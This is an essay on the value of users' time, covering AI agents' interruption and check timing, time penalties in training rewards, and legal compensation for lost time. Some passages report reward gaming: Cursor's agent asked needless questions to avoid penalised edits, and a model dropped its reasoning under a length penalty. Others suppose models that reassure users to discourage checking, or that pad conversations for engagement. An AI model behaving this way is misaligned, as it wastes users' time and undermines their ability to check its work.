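| Do nothing | 60 | 0 | 60*p* |

To keep the user's loss lowest, LookOut should do nothing when *p* is below 10%, ask when *p* is between 10% and 87.5%, and fill in the appointment when *p* is above 87.5%.

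These thresholds depend on the user's situation. Horvitz notes that unwanted help does more harm when someone is concentrating on another task. If removing an unwanted appointment took 80 seconds, LookOut should act without asking only when the probability that the user wants an appointment is above about 94%. A rushed user loses more when help fails to appear. If making the appointment by hand took 120 seconds, LookOut should start asking at a probability of 4.5%.

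The time a user loses to the question matters most. If an interruption raised that time from 5 seconds to 20, asking would be the best choice only between 40% and 50%. Above about 22 seconds, asking would never be the best choice.

LookOut also had ways to waste less of users' time when it guessed wrong. When it couldn't tell which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. It waited longer before offering help with long messages, because people wanted to finish reading first. Horvitz doesn't report how much time any of this saved.

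### When an agent should stop for a check

Horvitz's rule covers one decision at a time. An agent that takes dozens of steps can make a mistake early and build on it, so the best time to interrupt the user depends on all the later steps. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treated the timing of these interruptions as a scheduling problem.

In an initial study of eight people supervising commercial agents, most went through the same four stages. They checked whether the result looked right. If it didn't, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the error, corrected the first wrong step, and waited while the agent redid everything from there.

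The model puts a time on each stage. If the user has verified the work up to step *i* and will next check it after step *j*, the expected time still to come is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *P* × *V*(*j*) + Σ *q*ₘ × [*D*ₘ + *k* + *R*ₘ + *V*(*m* − 1)],

with the sum running over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*.

- *c* is the time to confirm the result at step *j*.
- *P* is the probability that all the steps since the last check are right.
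- *q*ₘ is the probability that the first error is at step *m*.
- *D*ₘ is the time to inspect the steps one by one until the user reaches step *m*.
- *k* is the time to explain the correction.
- *R*ₘ is the time the agent takes to redo steps *m* to *j*.
- *V*(*i*) is the lowest value of *T*(*i*, *j*) over all the places where the next check could go.

After an error at step *m*, the user has verified the work only up to step *m* − 1, so the remaining time is *V*(*m* − 1). The agent may get the redone steps wrong again. The algorithm finds the best schedule by starting at the last step, where the user always checks, and working back to the beginning.

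A small example shows what drives the result. An agent has two steps that take 10 minutes each, and each is right 80% of the time. The user needs 1 minute to confirm a result, 1 to inspect a step and 1 to explain a correction. Once the first step is verified,

*V*(1) = 1 + 0.2 × [1 + 1 + 10 + *V*(1)],

which gives 4.25 minutes. Checking after each step therefore costs 8.5 minutes on top of the agent's first run. Checking only at the end costs 10.2, because an error in the first step ruins the second as well. If each step is right 95% of the time, checking only at the end is better, at 2.9 minutes against 3.4. The two schedules tie when about 8% of steps go wrong.

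The user spends most of that time waiting for the agent to redo its work. If the user can do something equally valuable during a redo, the time lost at 80% falls to 3.5 minutes for checking twice and 2.7 for checking once, and checking once is better at any error rate. So whether extra checks are worthwhile depends heavily on whether the user is stuck waiting, as the choice between models A and B did.

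Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every task once with the scheduled checks and once with a single check at the end. The scheduled checks cut the average time by 13.5%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. Each check was also quicker, because people had fewer steps to think about.

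Almost all the time saved came from cases where the error was made early. Scheduled checks saved about 29% of the time when the error was near the start and 2% when it was in the middle, but added 4.5% when it was near the end.

The saving may be smaller in practice. Every run in the comparison contained a planted error. At the success rates that Zhou and colleagues used in their model, about a third of runs would have no error, and extra checks would only slow those down. The agent's work made up 78% of the total time, so someone with other things to do while it ran would gain less. The model also assumes that a check always finds the error, but people failed to identify the error in 5 of the 40 trials in the preliminary study.

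### What a question buys

Unlike a check on work the agent has done, a clarifying question is about what the user wants. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents use clarifying questions by deleting necessary information, such as which file to use, from well-specified tasks. The agents could ask a simulated user, a language model that had the missing information.

In one experiment, Pu and colleagues varied how disruptive an interruption seemed. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 either a note about its user or no note, and counted how many more of each task's checkpoints (intermediate goals) it reached when it could ask questions. When it couldn't ask questions, it reached 39.3% of the checkpoints.

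| Note about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Rise in checkpoints reached (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Busy executive, to be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Supervisor, waiting beside the agent to answer | 266 | 25.6 |

Pu and colleagues didn't assign a value to the user's time, but their results allow a rough estimate of how much work each question saved. The estimate assumes that each task takes an hour by hand and that the user saves time in proportion to the checkpoints reached. With the executive's note, the agent asked 62 fewer questions over 300 runs than with no note and scored 6.6 points lower, a loss of about 19 minutes of work for each question avoided. Few interruptions take up that much time, so the agent was too reluctant to disturb the executive. With the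 supervisor's note, the agent asked 80 more questions than with no note and scored 2.3 points higher, a gain of about 5 minutes for each extra question. Those questions were worth asking only if the interruption and the answer together took less than 5 minutes.

Counting questions is a crude way to measure the burden on a user, because a question counts once however long it takes to answer. When Pu and colleagues had a language model look for faults in the agents' questions, the most common fault was packing several questions into one.

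Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, score the whole conversation instead. Each test begins with an ambiguous request that has several possible meanings, and the model's reward is

*R* = *U* − λ*N* − *P*.

*U* is 1 if the model settles on the right meaning and 0 otherwise, *N* is the number of tokens the model produces, λ is the weight on each token, and *P* is the total of the penalties for faults such as asking about something already settled. The model's regret is the reward a reference strategy earns on the same request minus the model's reward.

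K2-Think V2 found the right meaning in 74% of conversations and GPT-4.1 in 79%, but their rewards were −4.24 and 0.66. K2-Think took 3.4 times as many turns, and its token penalty was 40 times as high. The score therefore depends much more on how much text a model produces than on how often it interrupts the user. If K2-Think's tokens were mostly reasoning that the user never sees, the user would spend some time waiting for them but none reading them. If a user spent ten minutes looking up an order number to answer a question, that time would add nothing to the penalty.

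The users in these conversations were simulated too. When Ta and colleagues made them answer vaguely, Qwen 3.5 Flash needed almost twice as many turns and succeeded slightly less often. Clarification probably takes more of people's time when they don't know exactly what they want, although only an experiment with real users could show how much.

### Asking too late

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined how the value of an answer changes as an agent works. They supplied the missing information in 84 tasks from *LHAW* after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions. The table gives the share of tool-use tasks that agents completed in at least one of three attempts.

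| Information arrives after | Missing goal | Missing input, such as a data source |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (complete instructions) | 80% | 57% |
| 10% | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that learns its goal late has already built the wrong thing, but an agent that lacks a file can sometimes find it without help. The groups were small, with 18 combinations of task and model for missing goals and 28 for missing inputs. On a set of software problems, agents that learned the goal after 90% of their actions still succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. This result is an exception to the claim in the paper's abstract that clarification after the halfway point is worse than none.

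Late answers also waste work. On simulated office tasks, agents wasted none of their actions before the answer when it came 10% of the way through, but about 22% when it came 90% of the way through. Gulati and colleagues counted an action as wasted if a fully informed agent didn't take it. They call this measure an upper bound because some exploration is useful.

These are the agent's actions, not minutes of the user's time. If a run takes 30 minutes and the answer comes after 27, about 6 minutes of work are wasted, assuming that all actions take equally long. A user who is waiting loses those 6 minutes, but one who is at lunch loses almost nothing unless they come back to find that the agent stopped halfway to ask a question. Asking questions early avoids both problems because the user has just written the request and is probably still there.

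In a separate test, three models could decide when to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three models are about a year old, and newer ones may time their questions better.

### Time in training rewards

Ordinary training can discourage clarifying questions. If the reward depends only on the next reply, a complete answer based on a wrong guess may score higher than a question that would have prevented the mistake.

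Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, therefore reward each reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation. A simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns, and the reward for the result is

task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity.

The token penalty counts the tokens the user reads or writes, and a language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. This penalizes the user's effort more directly than most rewards do, but it counts a word read the same as a word typed, although typing is much slower. The penalty is also capped at 1, so once a conversation reaches the cap, further padding adds no penalty.

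Wu and colleagues also timed real people, which is rare in this area. They had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants. Those using the trained model took 10.4% less time than those using the original model, or roughly 3 minutes less. They took 15.6% less time than those whose assistant had only been told to ask questions, because that assistant often asked unnecessary ones. Everyone had to complete at least eight turns, so the study could not measure time saved by finishing in fewer.

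On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

Cursor, the company behind the code editor of the same name, charges for unwanted suggestions. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and either shows it or stays silent. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 if the programmer accepts the suggestion, −0.25 if they reject it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

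0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so the model should show suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of acceptance. This is Horvitz's rule with one threshold, and it treats one accepted suggestion as worth three rejected ones.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If they had previously accepted 30 out of 100 suggestions, they would now see 79, still accept about 30, and reject 49 instead of 70. That probably saved time, but the reward doesn't penalize the time spent checking accepted code, and the study of Copilot sessions found that programmers often accept suggestions before reading them.

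Newer rewards for agents mostly charge for length. The incentive is strong, since Sun and colleagues found that a model's highest effort setting can cost up to 42 times as much as its lowest on tasks that it solves at either. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor trained its coding agent with the penalty

*C*(*x*) = [(1 + *kx*)^(1 − *q*) − 1] / [*k*(1 − *q*)],

where *x* is a weighted total of tokens, tool calls and turns, and *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, for example, raising *x* from 0 to 3 adds 2 to the penalty, but raising it from 99 to 102 adds only 0.3. The report justifies this by the developer's experience, on the grounds that extra effort is more noticeable on an easy task than on one with hundreds of tool calls. The agent learned to make several tool calls at once.

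A penalty per unit that falls as a task runs longer suits a user who leaves the task running and does something else. For a user who is stuck waiting, the penalty may need to rise instead, because in the second Lyft experiment each minute harmed customers more when the delay was longer.

*Forge*, the Chinese developer MiniMax's account of its training system, warns that rewarding only correctness produces agents that are correct but slow. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* reports that the company trained its M2 model with a reward for task completion time. Token counts can miss differences in completion time. An agent that runs four one-minute searches simultaneously may use as many tokens as one that runs them in sequence, but its user waits one minute instead of four.

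*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) describes a reward that penalizes an agent for asking questions that take effort to answer. The agent loses 0.5 for each question that requires high effort from the user and 0.1 for each that requires medium effort. It gains 0.05 if all its questions are easy to answer.

| Reward | What it charges for | Whose cost that mainly is |
|---|---|---|
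| *CollabLLM* | text the user reads and writes | the user's |
| Cursor Tab | rejected suggestions | the user's |
| Composer 2 | tokens, tool calls and turns | the provider's, and the user's if they are waiting |
| MiniMax M2 | elapsed time | the user's if they are waiting |
| *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* | effort of answering questions | the user's |

None of these charges for the minutes a person needs to check the result.

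### How time penalties go wrong

A time penalty determines how much success a model should give up for speed, and a penalty that is too high produces hasty work. Model A from the earlier comparison responds in 1 minute and fails 30% of the time, while model B takes 6 minutes and fails 10% of the time. If a developer rewards success with 1 point and deducts *w* points per minute, A scores 0.7 − *w* on average and B scores 0.9 − 6*w*. Training favours B if *w* is below 0.04 and A if it is above.

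A user spends 20 minutes redoing the task after a failure, so the penalty for a fully lost minute of waiting should be 1/20 of a point, or 0.05. For a user who loses only half of the waiting time, it should be 0.025. A developer who picked 0.1 because users complain about slow answers would push the model towards A, and this second user would lose an extra minute and a half per task.

*Kevin* (2025), which concerns a model trained to write code for graphics processors, reports a more severe failure in an experiment with a length penalty. Within 10 training steps, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and its reward collapsed. The researchers noticed because they could test the code automatically. If the model were writing a business plan or a legal summary, the user would have to discover the problem.

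Penalties on length can also make answers terse. *Scaling Up Efficient Small Language Models Serving and Deployment* (2025) describes a model trained to shorten job descriptions for a search system. When the penalty was heavy, the model began writing in clipped notes. This did little harm because another model read them, but a person might need longer to check such notes. Cutting an answer from 400 words to 100 saves a little over a minute of reading at 250 words a minute. If the cut removes the sources and adds 3 minutes of checking, the user loses almost 2 minutes overall.

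*Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* (2026) reports that penalizing the number of interactions can reduce the user's effort but also make the agent worse at its task, because it stops gathering the information it needs.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trained its agent on the reactions of real users. Part of the reward depended on the edits the agent made, and it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write. Without intervention, it would have made fewer and fewer edits.

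The incentive is easy to reproduce. If a good edit scores 1, a bad one −1 and a question 0, an edit with a 40% chance of being good has an expected score of −0.2, so the agent does better by asking, even if the answer tells it nothing. The Tab model could also score zero by avoiding a risk, but it did so by staying silent, which takes little of the user's time. A question takes more, so it should score below zero.

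Rewards also omit the time of anyone whose reactions the developer doesn't record. If Bob approves the faulty product descriptions and the company trains its model on his approval, the model learns to produce more of them, and the reward doesn't count the day Alice lost. Cursor tracks whether an agent's edit persists in the code. This would account for some of the time other people lose, because a colleague who removes the edit lowers the score, but it would still omit an hour that a colleague spends reviewing an edit before keeping it.

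Adding review time to the reward would create its own risk, because people can miss more mistakes when they review faster, as in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. A model could learn to sound so reassuring that people stop checking its work.

### Rewarding time spent in a product

Some objectives reward an assistant for taking more of users' time. Pu and colleagues note that engagement is a primary measure of success for some conversational assistants. If a developer measures engagement by session length, an assistant that answers a recipe question in 2 minutes scores worse than one that stretches the conversation to 8 minutes with suggestions and follow-up questions. A penalty on lost time would favour the shorter conversation.

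But someone who enjoys talking about food may prefer the longer conversation, and in DeSerpa's terms the extra 6 minutes are then leisure, not lost time. A log records 8 minutes in both cases. A developer could distinguish them by offering a quick answer first and letting users choose whether to continue. This method is imperfect because people misjudge how long things take, but it is better than treating every minute as proof of satisfaction.

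The risk in rewarding engagement comes from rewarding the time users spend, but a reward function can use other signs of engagement. *CollabLLM* uses the interactivity rating, which measures how actively the assistant works with the user. On the document task, training doubled that rating from 0.46 to 0.92 in simulated conversations while cutting the text per conversation by about a fifth. In the study with real people, 64% found the trained model highly engaging, compared with 43% for the original, and people using the trained model finished sooner.

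### Charging for the right minutes

One remedy for asking too many or too few questions is to reward each question for the information it yields. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) proposes a reward based on how much more likely the correct final answer becomes with the user's reply than without it. If the reply raises that probability from 20% to 60%, the reward is proportional to the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Repeating a question earns nothing. A separate model with fixed weights calculates the probabilities, so the reward doesn't drift as the agent trains. *IntentRL* (2026) takes a simpler approach and deducts points for repeated and off-topic questions.

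A reward for information alone would give the same score to two equally informative questions, even if one took ten minutes to answer and the other ten seconds. Adding a penalty for effort, like the one in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, would bring training close to Horvitz's rule that a system should ask only when the answer is worth more than the interruption. Ideally, the penalty would be based on how long real people take to answer, because a simulated user answers instantly and never has to search for a file.

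Overly terse answers might be prevented with the approach used in the job search system. Its developers rewarded summaries both for being short and for how well the search model could use them. They cut the descriptions by 93% while limiting the loss in ranking quality to 2%. A similar approach for human readers would measure how long people take to check an answer and how many planted errors they find. It should reward a shorter checking time only if people find at least as many errors as before.

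Developers also need to watch for behaviour that the reward didn't anticipate. Cursor noticed the surplus of questions because it monitored how often its agent made edits, and it changed the reward function to stabilise that rate. In tests that compared versions of the agent on real users, this kind of training made edits 2.3% more likely to persist, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.1% and cut response time by 10.3%. Considering all three measures is safer than considering speed alone, because an agent that saved time by doing careless work would probably have left more users dissatisfied. Cursor could measure lost time more closely by also recording how long users spend on each task, including the time they spend fixing the agent's work.

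## When courts compensate lost time

Training with a good reward function can make an AI system waste less of its users' time, but it doesn't compensate users for time they have already lost. They can ask the company for compensation and sue if it refuses. So far, the disputes courts have decided over lost time mostly concern cars, card fraud, bank queues and flights, not AI.

### Lost earnings and lost personal time

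In February 2014, General Motors recalled cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of the "run" position, stalling the engine and disabling the airbags. Owners sued over the fall in their cars' value and the time they spent getting the cars repaired. In *In re: General Motors LLC Ignition Switch Litigation* (Southern District of New York, 2018), Judge Jesse Furman had to decide whether the law of 47 US jurisdictions allows damages for that time.

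He concluded that 41 of them allow damages only for lost earnings or the equivalent. In those 41, an owner who missed a shift to take the car to a garage could claim the lost pay, but one who gave up a Saturday could claim nothing for the time. The other six (Colorado, New York, Ohio, Oklahoma, Utah and Virginia) also allow some claims for lost personal time, meaning time that cost the claimant no earnings.

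The "equivalent" of earnings can include unpaid time. Furman treated vacation days as a form of wages. He also listed 17 states where injured people can claim for housework they can no longer do or can do only more slowly. In an Alaska case, an economist valued such losses at $352,394. Courts can price housework because a household could hire someone else to do it, which isn't possible with leisure. A Maryland court used the going wage for domestic workers.

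Courts compensate people more readily for losing the use of a car than for losing their own time. Someone who loses the use of a car can often claim the cost of renting another, on the theory that they have lost the right to drive their own, whether or not they would have driven it. The owner usually gets nothing for the evenings spent arranging the repair.

The figure of 41 is weaker evidence against paying for personal time than it looks. Most of the precedents are about injured workers, and some are more than a century old. Judges in those cases equated lost time with lost pay, often without discussing free time. For Hawaii, Furman relied mainly on rulings from 1916 and 1918. He counted a state as refusing if he found no precedent for paying for personal time. He acknowledged that the refusal may date from an era when people valued free time less, but considered it a federal judge's job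 to apply state law, not to change it.

Furman also gave a policy reason, citing a 2015 case in which a federal court in Arkansas rejected a customer's claim for time spent arranging and waiting for repairs. That court feared that consumers could otherwise sue "every time they were on hold with a company's customer service line".

In five of the six more generous states, claims for personal time depend on a consumer protection statute. Several of these statutes set a sum that people can claim without proving a financial loss. The sum is $50 for deceptive practices and $500 for false advertising in New York, $500 in Colorado and $2,000 in Utah. Ohio's statute allows up to $5,000 for non-economic harm. A New York court awarded $50 to a man who had travelled to a car showroom because of a misleading advertisement. Oklahoma allows personal-time claims more widely, though Furman called the question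 close. His main authority was a 1916 ruling that awarded people money for long journeys to three trials and did not mention their wages.

Small sums like these rarely justify a lawsuit unless many customers sue together. But Utah's statute doesn't allow its $2,000 award in class actions, and General Motors argued that Colorado's and Ohio's statutes had similar limits. Furman left that question for later, so owners knew which claims they could pursue but didn't yet know whether anyone would be paid.

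### Hours spent cleaning up after a data breach

Between December 2007 and March 2008, thieves stole up to 4.2 million card numbers from Hannaford, a supermarket chain. Some customers then had to find fraudulent charges and persuade their banks to reverse them. By the time the case reached Maine's highest court, the banks had refunded all the named plaintiffs, so the main remaining question was whether they could claim compensation for their time.

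The Maine Supreme Judicial Court held in *In re Hannaford Bros. Co. Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2010) that customers could not recover damages for the time and effort they spent dealing with a data breach, either for negligence or for breach of an implied contract. Under Maine law, lost time and effort are not an injury unless they cost the person earnings or the chance to earn. The court considered the customers' trouble one of the ordinary frustrations of life.

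The law expects victims to take reasonable steps to limit their losses, and it lets them recover the cost of doing so. The customers argued that they had taken such steps by chasing the charges. The court replied that this rule covers only kinds of loss that the law already recognises, and inconvenience isn't one of them.

In 2011, a federal appeals court applied Maine law to the same breach and let customers claim for card replacement fees and identity theft insurance. A customer could therefore recover $20 spent on precautions but nothing for twenty hours spent on the phone, which creates an odd incentive to spend money rather than time.

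Maine does allow victims of false imprisonment, nuisance and abuse of process to claim compensation for lost time without showing any injury or damage to property. Its judges can evidently put a value on lost time, so the refusal in *Hannaford* is better explained by reluctance to expand liability for carelessness than by the difficulty of pricing time.

### The right to sue and the right to damages

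Before a US federal court considers damages, the plaintiff must show a concrete injury, a requirement called standing. Lost time can be enough for standing even if state law doesn't allow damages for it.

In 2018, the federal appeals court in Chicago revived a lawsuit that customers had brought against the bookseller Barnes & Noble after thieves stole card details from its payment terminals. The court reasoned that time spent dealing with the consequences of the theft is a loss because people could have used it for something else. It added that such a loss can justify damages as well as give people standing to sue, but the customers still had to show that Barnes & Noble had broken a law that entitled them to compensation.

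In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a risk of future harm is not enough by itself to sue for damages in federal court. People who spent hours reversing actual fraud are therefore in a stronger position than people who spent hours guarding against fraud that never happened. But in 2023, the federal appeals court in Boston accepted time spent on precautions as an injury when the risk of misuse was substantial and imminent.

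In a settlement, a company can agree to pay for lost time that a court might not have made it pay for. After a 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax exposed the data of about 147 million people, the company agreed to pay victims $25 an hour, regardless of their earnings, for up to 20 hours spent on tasks such as freezing accounts. Victims could claim the first ten hours by describing what they had done, but needed documents to claim more.

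The $25 hourly rate in the Equifax settlement is close to the $25.81 that the FTC later used for shoppers' time. The settlement capped the total for time claims, so each payment could shrink if many people filed. The parties negotiated the rate, and no court found that an hour of a victim's time was worth $25.

### Brazil's productive deviation

Brazilian lawyers have gone further than American ones in treating consumers' time as something the law should protect for its own sake. Felker, Brizzi and Richter (2025), in *A tutela jurídica do tempo do consumidor e seus desafios*, trace much of this to Marcos Dessaune, who published a book in 2011 on the consumer's "productive deviation". This occurs when a supplier causes a problem and fails to deal with it properly, forcing the customer to give up other activities to get it solved. Dessaune includes any activity the customer would have preferred,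 even if it isn't productive in the usual sense.

In later work, Dessaune argued that productive deviation harms a person's life even when it costs no money. He wanted courts to presume this harm once the deviation was proved, and to hold the supplier liable without proof of fault. Compensation would usually be moral damages, the Brazilian term for payment for certain non-financial losses.

Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for most non-constitutional matters, has compensated lost time most readily in collective cases. In 2019 it unanimously awarded collective moral damages because of society's interest in making the most of its productive resources (Superior Tribunal de Justiça, 2019). *REsp 1929288 / TO* (Superior Tribunal de Justiça, 2022) concerned cash machines that were broken or empty and queues that repeatedly exceeded a city's legal limit. The court presumed collective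 harm from the conduct itself.

Individual customers have to prove more. In April 2024, the court issued a binding rule that a bank's failure to meet a legal time limit for service doesn't by itself prove moral damage. The man in that case had not shown how the queue harmed him, so the court called the wait an everyday annoyance. The Tribunal de Justiça do Estado do Paraná's *Incidente de Resolução de Demandas Repetitivas nº 0004471-77.2019.8.16.0000* (2024) shows why a national rule was needed. According to the customer who brought it, the same panel of judges in Paraná had awarded damages for long bank queues in 2017 and refused them in 2018.

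Treating collective and individual claims differently makes sense if the aim is to change how banks behave. An extra half-hour in a queue may do one customer little harm, but a bank that saves money by keeping thousands of people waiting does a lot of harm in total. But collective damages in Brazil normally go to a public fund, so they put pressure on the bank without compensating the people who waited.

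### How often Brazilian judges pay

Felker and colleagues found 81 appeal rulings from Rio Grande do Sul, a state in southern Brazil, that mentioned productive deviation in the first half of 2024 or shortly after.

| Outcome | Rulings |
|---|---|
| Judges accepted the theory and awarded damages | 7 |
| Judges accepted the theory but refused damages | 68 |
| Judges rejected the theory | 4 |
| Judges didn't reach the question | 2 |

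Consumers therefore won damages in fewer than one in ten cases. Judges mostly refused damages because the consumer hadn't proved a serious disruption to daily life, and they rarely objected to the theory. Even in the seven successful cases, lost time was only one of the reasons for the award.

The search behind these figures covered one state and found only rulings that used the phrase "productive deviation", so it missed any that paid for lost time under another name. It also left out cases that ended before an appeal. The figures therefore don't measure how Brazilian courts treat lost time in general.

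It is difficult to distinguish productive deviation from what Brazilian judges call mere annoyance. Chambers' *Civil Liability for the Loss of Consumers' Productive Time* suggests checking for a genuine problem, either an unlawful act or a failure to fix the problem, and a proven loss of time that caused actual harm. A person who spent four hours on the phone may be able to prove the hours with a call log, but not what they would have done instead.

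Felker and colleagues propose that judges look more closely at how the supplier handles complaints. If it runs a quick and effective complaints service, an occasional lost hour is probably mere annoyance. If it doesn't, the judge should be more willing to award damages. They mention a similar test by the legal scholar Laís Bergstein, based on whether the supplier could have avoided the problem with measures suited to its size. Focusing on the supplier seems an improvement, because a company knows how many people answer its phones, while a customer can rarely prove how they would have spent a lost afternoon. However, a well-run company can still waste a week of one customer's time, and that customer would find it harder to win damages.

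Of the 81 rulings, 49 were against banks, telecommunications companies and similar firms. Regulators already supervise most of these, so Felker and colleagues suggest letting regulators set fixed compensation for common failures. Customers could then claim without going to court, and companies would know in advance what each failure would cost.

### Delayed flights and spoilt holidays

Their model is the European Union's Regulation 261/2004 on air travel. As adopted, it entitled passengers to €250, €400 or €600 for a cancelled flight, depending mainly on the distance. In 2009, the EU's highest court extended the same sums to passengers who arrive at least three hours late. Airlines don't have to pay if extraordinary circumstances, such as dangerous weather, caused the cancellation or delay.

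Passengers don't have to prove their loss, which saves effort but means the compensation poorly matches the time lost. On a short flight, the same payment works out to €83 an hour for a three-hour delay and €25 an hour for a ten-hour delay, while passengers delayed two hours and fifty minutes get nothing. Once a flight is three hours late, this payment gives the airline little further reason to hurry.

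English judges have awarded damages for spoilt holidays without a set tariff. In *Jarvis v Swans Tours* (1973), a solicitor had paid £63.45 for a two-week winter holiday advertised as a lively house party. There were 13 guests in the first week, and he was the only guest in the second. The trial judge awarded him £31.72, half the price. The Court of Appeal raised this to £125 because he had lost the enjoyment the company had promised him. He presumably received his salary as usual, so he would have had no lost earnings to claim.

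In *Leitner* (2002), the EU's highest court ruled that the directive on package holidays gives travellers a right to compensation for lost enjoyment. The case concerned a ten-year-old girl who spent much of her holiday ill with food poisoning. A child has no wage, so lost earnings would be a poor measure of this kind of harm.

Holiday companies sell enjoyable time, so a bad holiday defeats the purpose of the contract. Time is less obviously part of what a bank or a car repair shop sells, so a customer who sued one over lost time would have to argue that saving time was part of the service.

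### Wasted staff time

When a fault takes up employees' time, the employer usually pays them the same salary as before, so it is unclear what the employer has lost. Furman's ruling cites a 1980 US case in which a federal appeals court refused damages for time an employee spent on a faulty product, because there was no evidence that the employer had paid anything extra for that time.

English courts are more willing to infer a loss. In *Aerospace Publishing v Thames Water* (2007), a burst water main flooded a publisher's archive, and its staff spent a long time dealing with the damage. The Court of Appeal allowed a claim for their time and set out what a business has to prove:

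- The business must show that the fault diverted staff from their work, and for how long, preferably with records made at the time.
- It must show that the diversion significantly disrupted its business.
- A court can then usually infer that the staff would otherwise have brought in at least as much revenue as they cost to employ, unless the defendant shows otherwise.

Suppose four employees each spend 30 hours on a fault and cost £25 an hour to employ. With timesheets and evidence that other work fell behind, the employer can claim 4 × 30 × £25 = £3,000. If the employees dealt with the fault during a quiet week and no other work fell behind, the claim should fail.

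The requirement of significant disruption excludes losses that come in small pieces. If 400 employees each lose 18 minutes, the employer loses the same 120 hours, but probably has no timesheets recording the loss and no single project that fell behind. BetterUp's survey of workslop, which relied on what people remembered of a month, would be weak evidence for such a claim.

### Deterrence against insurance

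These rulings reflect a disagreement about what damages are for. In *Time is Money?*, Visscher (2014) sets out the two main positions in the economics of law.

Under the prevention theory, damages should make companies take enough care. A company that pays for only part of the harm it does will spend too little on avoiding it. The company should therefore pay for every kind of loss, including non-pecuniary losses such as a lost afternoon.

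Under the insurance theory, damages are a kind of insurance that customers buy without choosing to, because companies add the expected cost to their prices. Rational people insure against losing money because each euro matters more to them when they have fewer. A purely non-pecuniary loss leaves them with as many euros as before, so unless it makes each euro more useful, they have no reason to insure against it, and the law shouldn't make them do so.

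A made-up example shows when the two theories conflict. Suppose a fault in a product wastes ten hours for one in every 100 customers, and each affected customer values those hours at €200. If the company has to compensate them, it would pay an average of €2 per customer. When preventing the fault costs €1 per customer, the company prevents it, and customers are better off even if it adds the full €1 to the price. When prevention costs €3, the company lets the fault happen, pays the damages and adds €2 to the price, so customers end up buying insurance that they may not have wanted.

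Visscher sides with prevention and gives several replies to the insurance theory. People may lack such insurance because they underestimate the risk or because insurers can't check claims, rather than because they don't want it. Lost time can also make money more useful. Someone stuck abroad after an accident may use up the leave they had saved for painting the house, and then have to hire a painter. And people who wouldn't insure against a loss might still pay to prevent it.

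The last reply is the strongest, because it holds even if the insurance theory is right about what people would buy. But it only supports making the company pay, and doesn't require that the money go to the customer. A fine of €200 would deter the company just as well and wouldn't force any insurance on customers. Private damages have a practical advantage, because they give the customer, who knows about the lost afternoon, a reason to report it.

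If the customer is to receive the money, the amount depends on what the court wants to achieve. In Visscher's numerical example, a person with €20,000 would pay €7,000 to avoid a serious non-pecuniary loss, but would need €13,000 afterwards to be as well off as before. Visscher favours the smaller amount because it is what prevention is worth to the victim in advance. A court that wanted to restore the victim's well-being would have to award the larger one. The gap should be much smaller for a lost afternoon, though people's dislike of losses would probably keep it from closing.

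### Visscher's €2.50 an hour

Companies decide how much care to take before they know whom they will harm. Visscher therefore argues that damages need to be right only on average, and courts shouldn't spend much money finding out what an hour was worth to each claimant. He proposes a standard rate for the non-pecuniary part of lost time, starting from the idea that losing an hour is almost never as bad as losing an hour of life.

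Health economists measure life in quality-adjusted life years, in which 1 is a year in perfect health. A study of ten European countries valued one such year at €65,500. Visscher divides this by the hours in a year:

€65,500 / 8,766 ≈ €7.47 an hour.

This is his upper limit. To estimate the loss within it, he uses a standard health questionnaire that scores a person's quality of life. For someone otherwise healthy and happy, the score is

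*u* = 1.371*b* − 0.371,

where *b* is 1 for a happy person, 0.85 for a somewhat unhappy one and 0.64 for a very unhappy one. Becoming somewhat unhappy lowers the score by 0.21, and becoming very unhappy lowers it by 0.49. Multiplying by €7.47 gives €1.54 and €3.69 an hour. Visscher rounds these to a range of €1.50 to €3.50, with an average of €2.50, or €60 for a full day, in 2011 prices. Any lost earnings would come on top.

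The proposal is easy to use, but the rate is probably too low because it spreads the value of a year over every hour, including the third or so that people spend asleep. Spreading that value over 16 waking hours a day raises the upper limit to about €11.20 an hour and the range to roughly €2.30 to €5.50. The limit also depends heavily on the chosen value of life. Visscher mentions American estimates of the value of a year of life that would give a non-pecuniary value of €9.53 to €14.29 an hour for people under 65.

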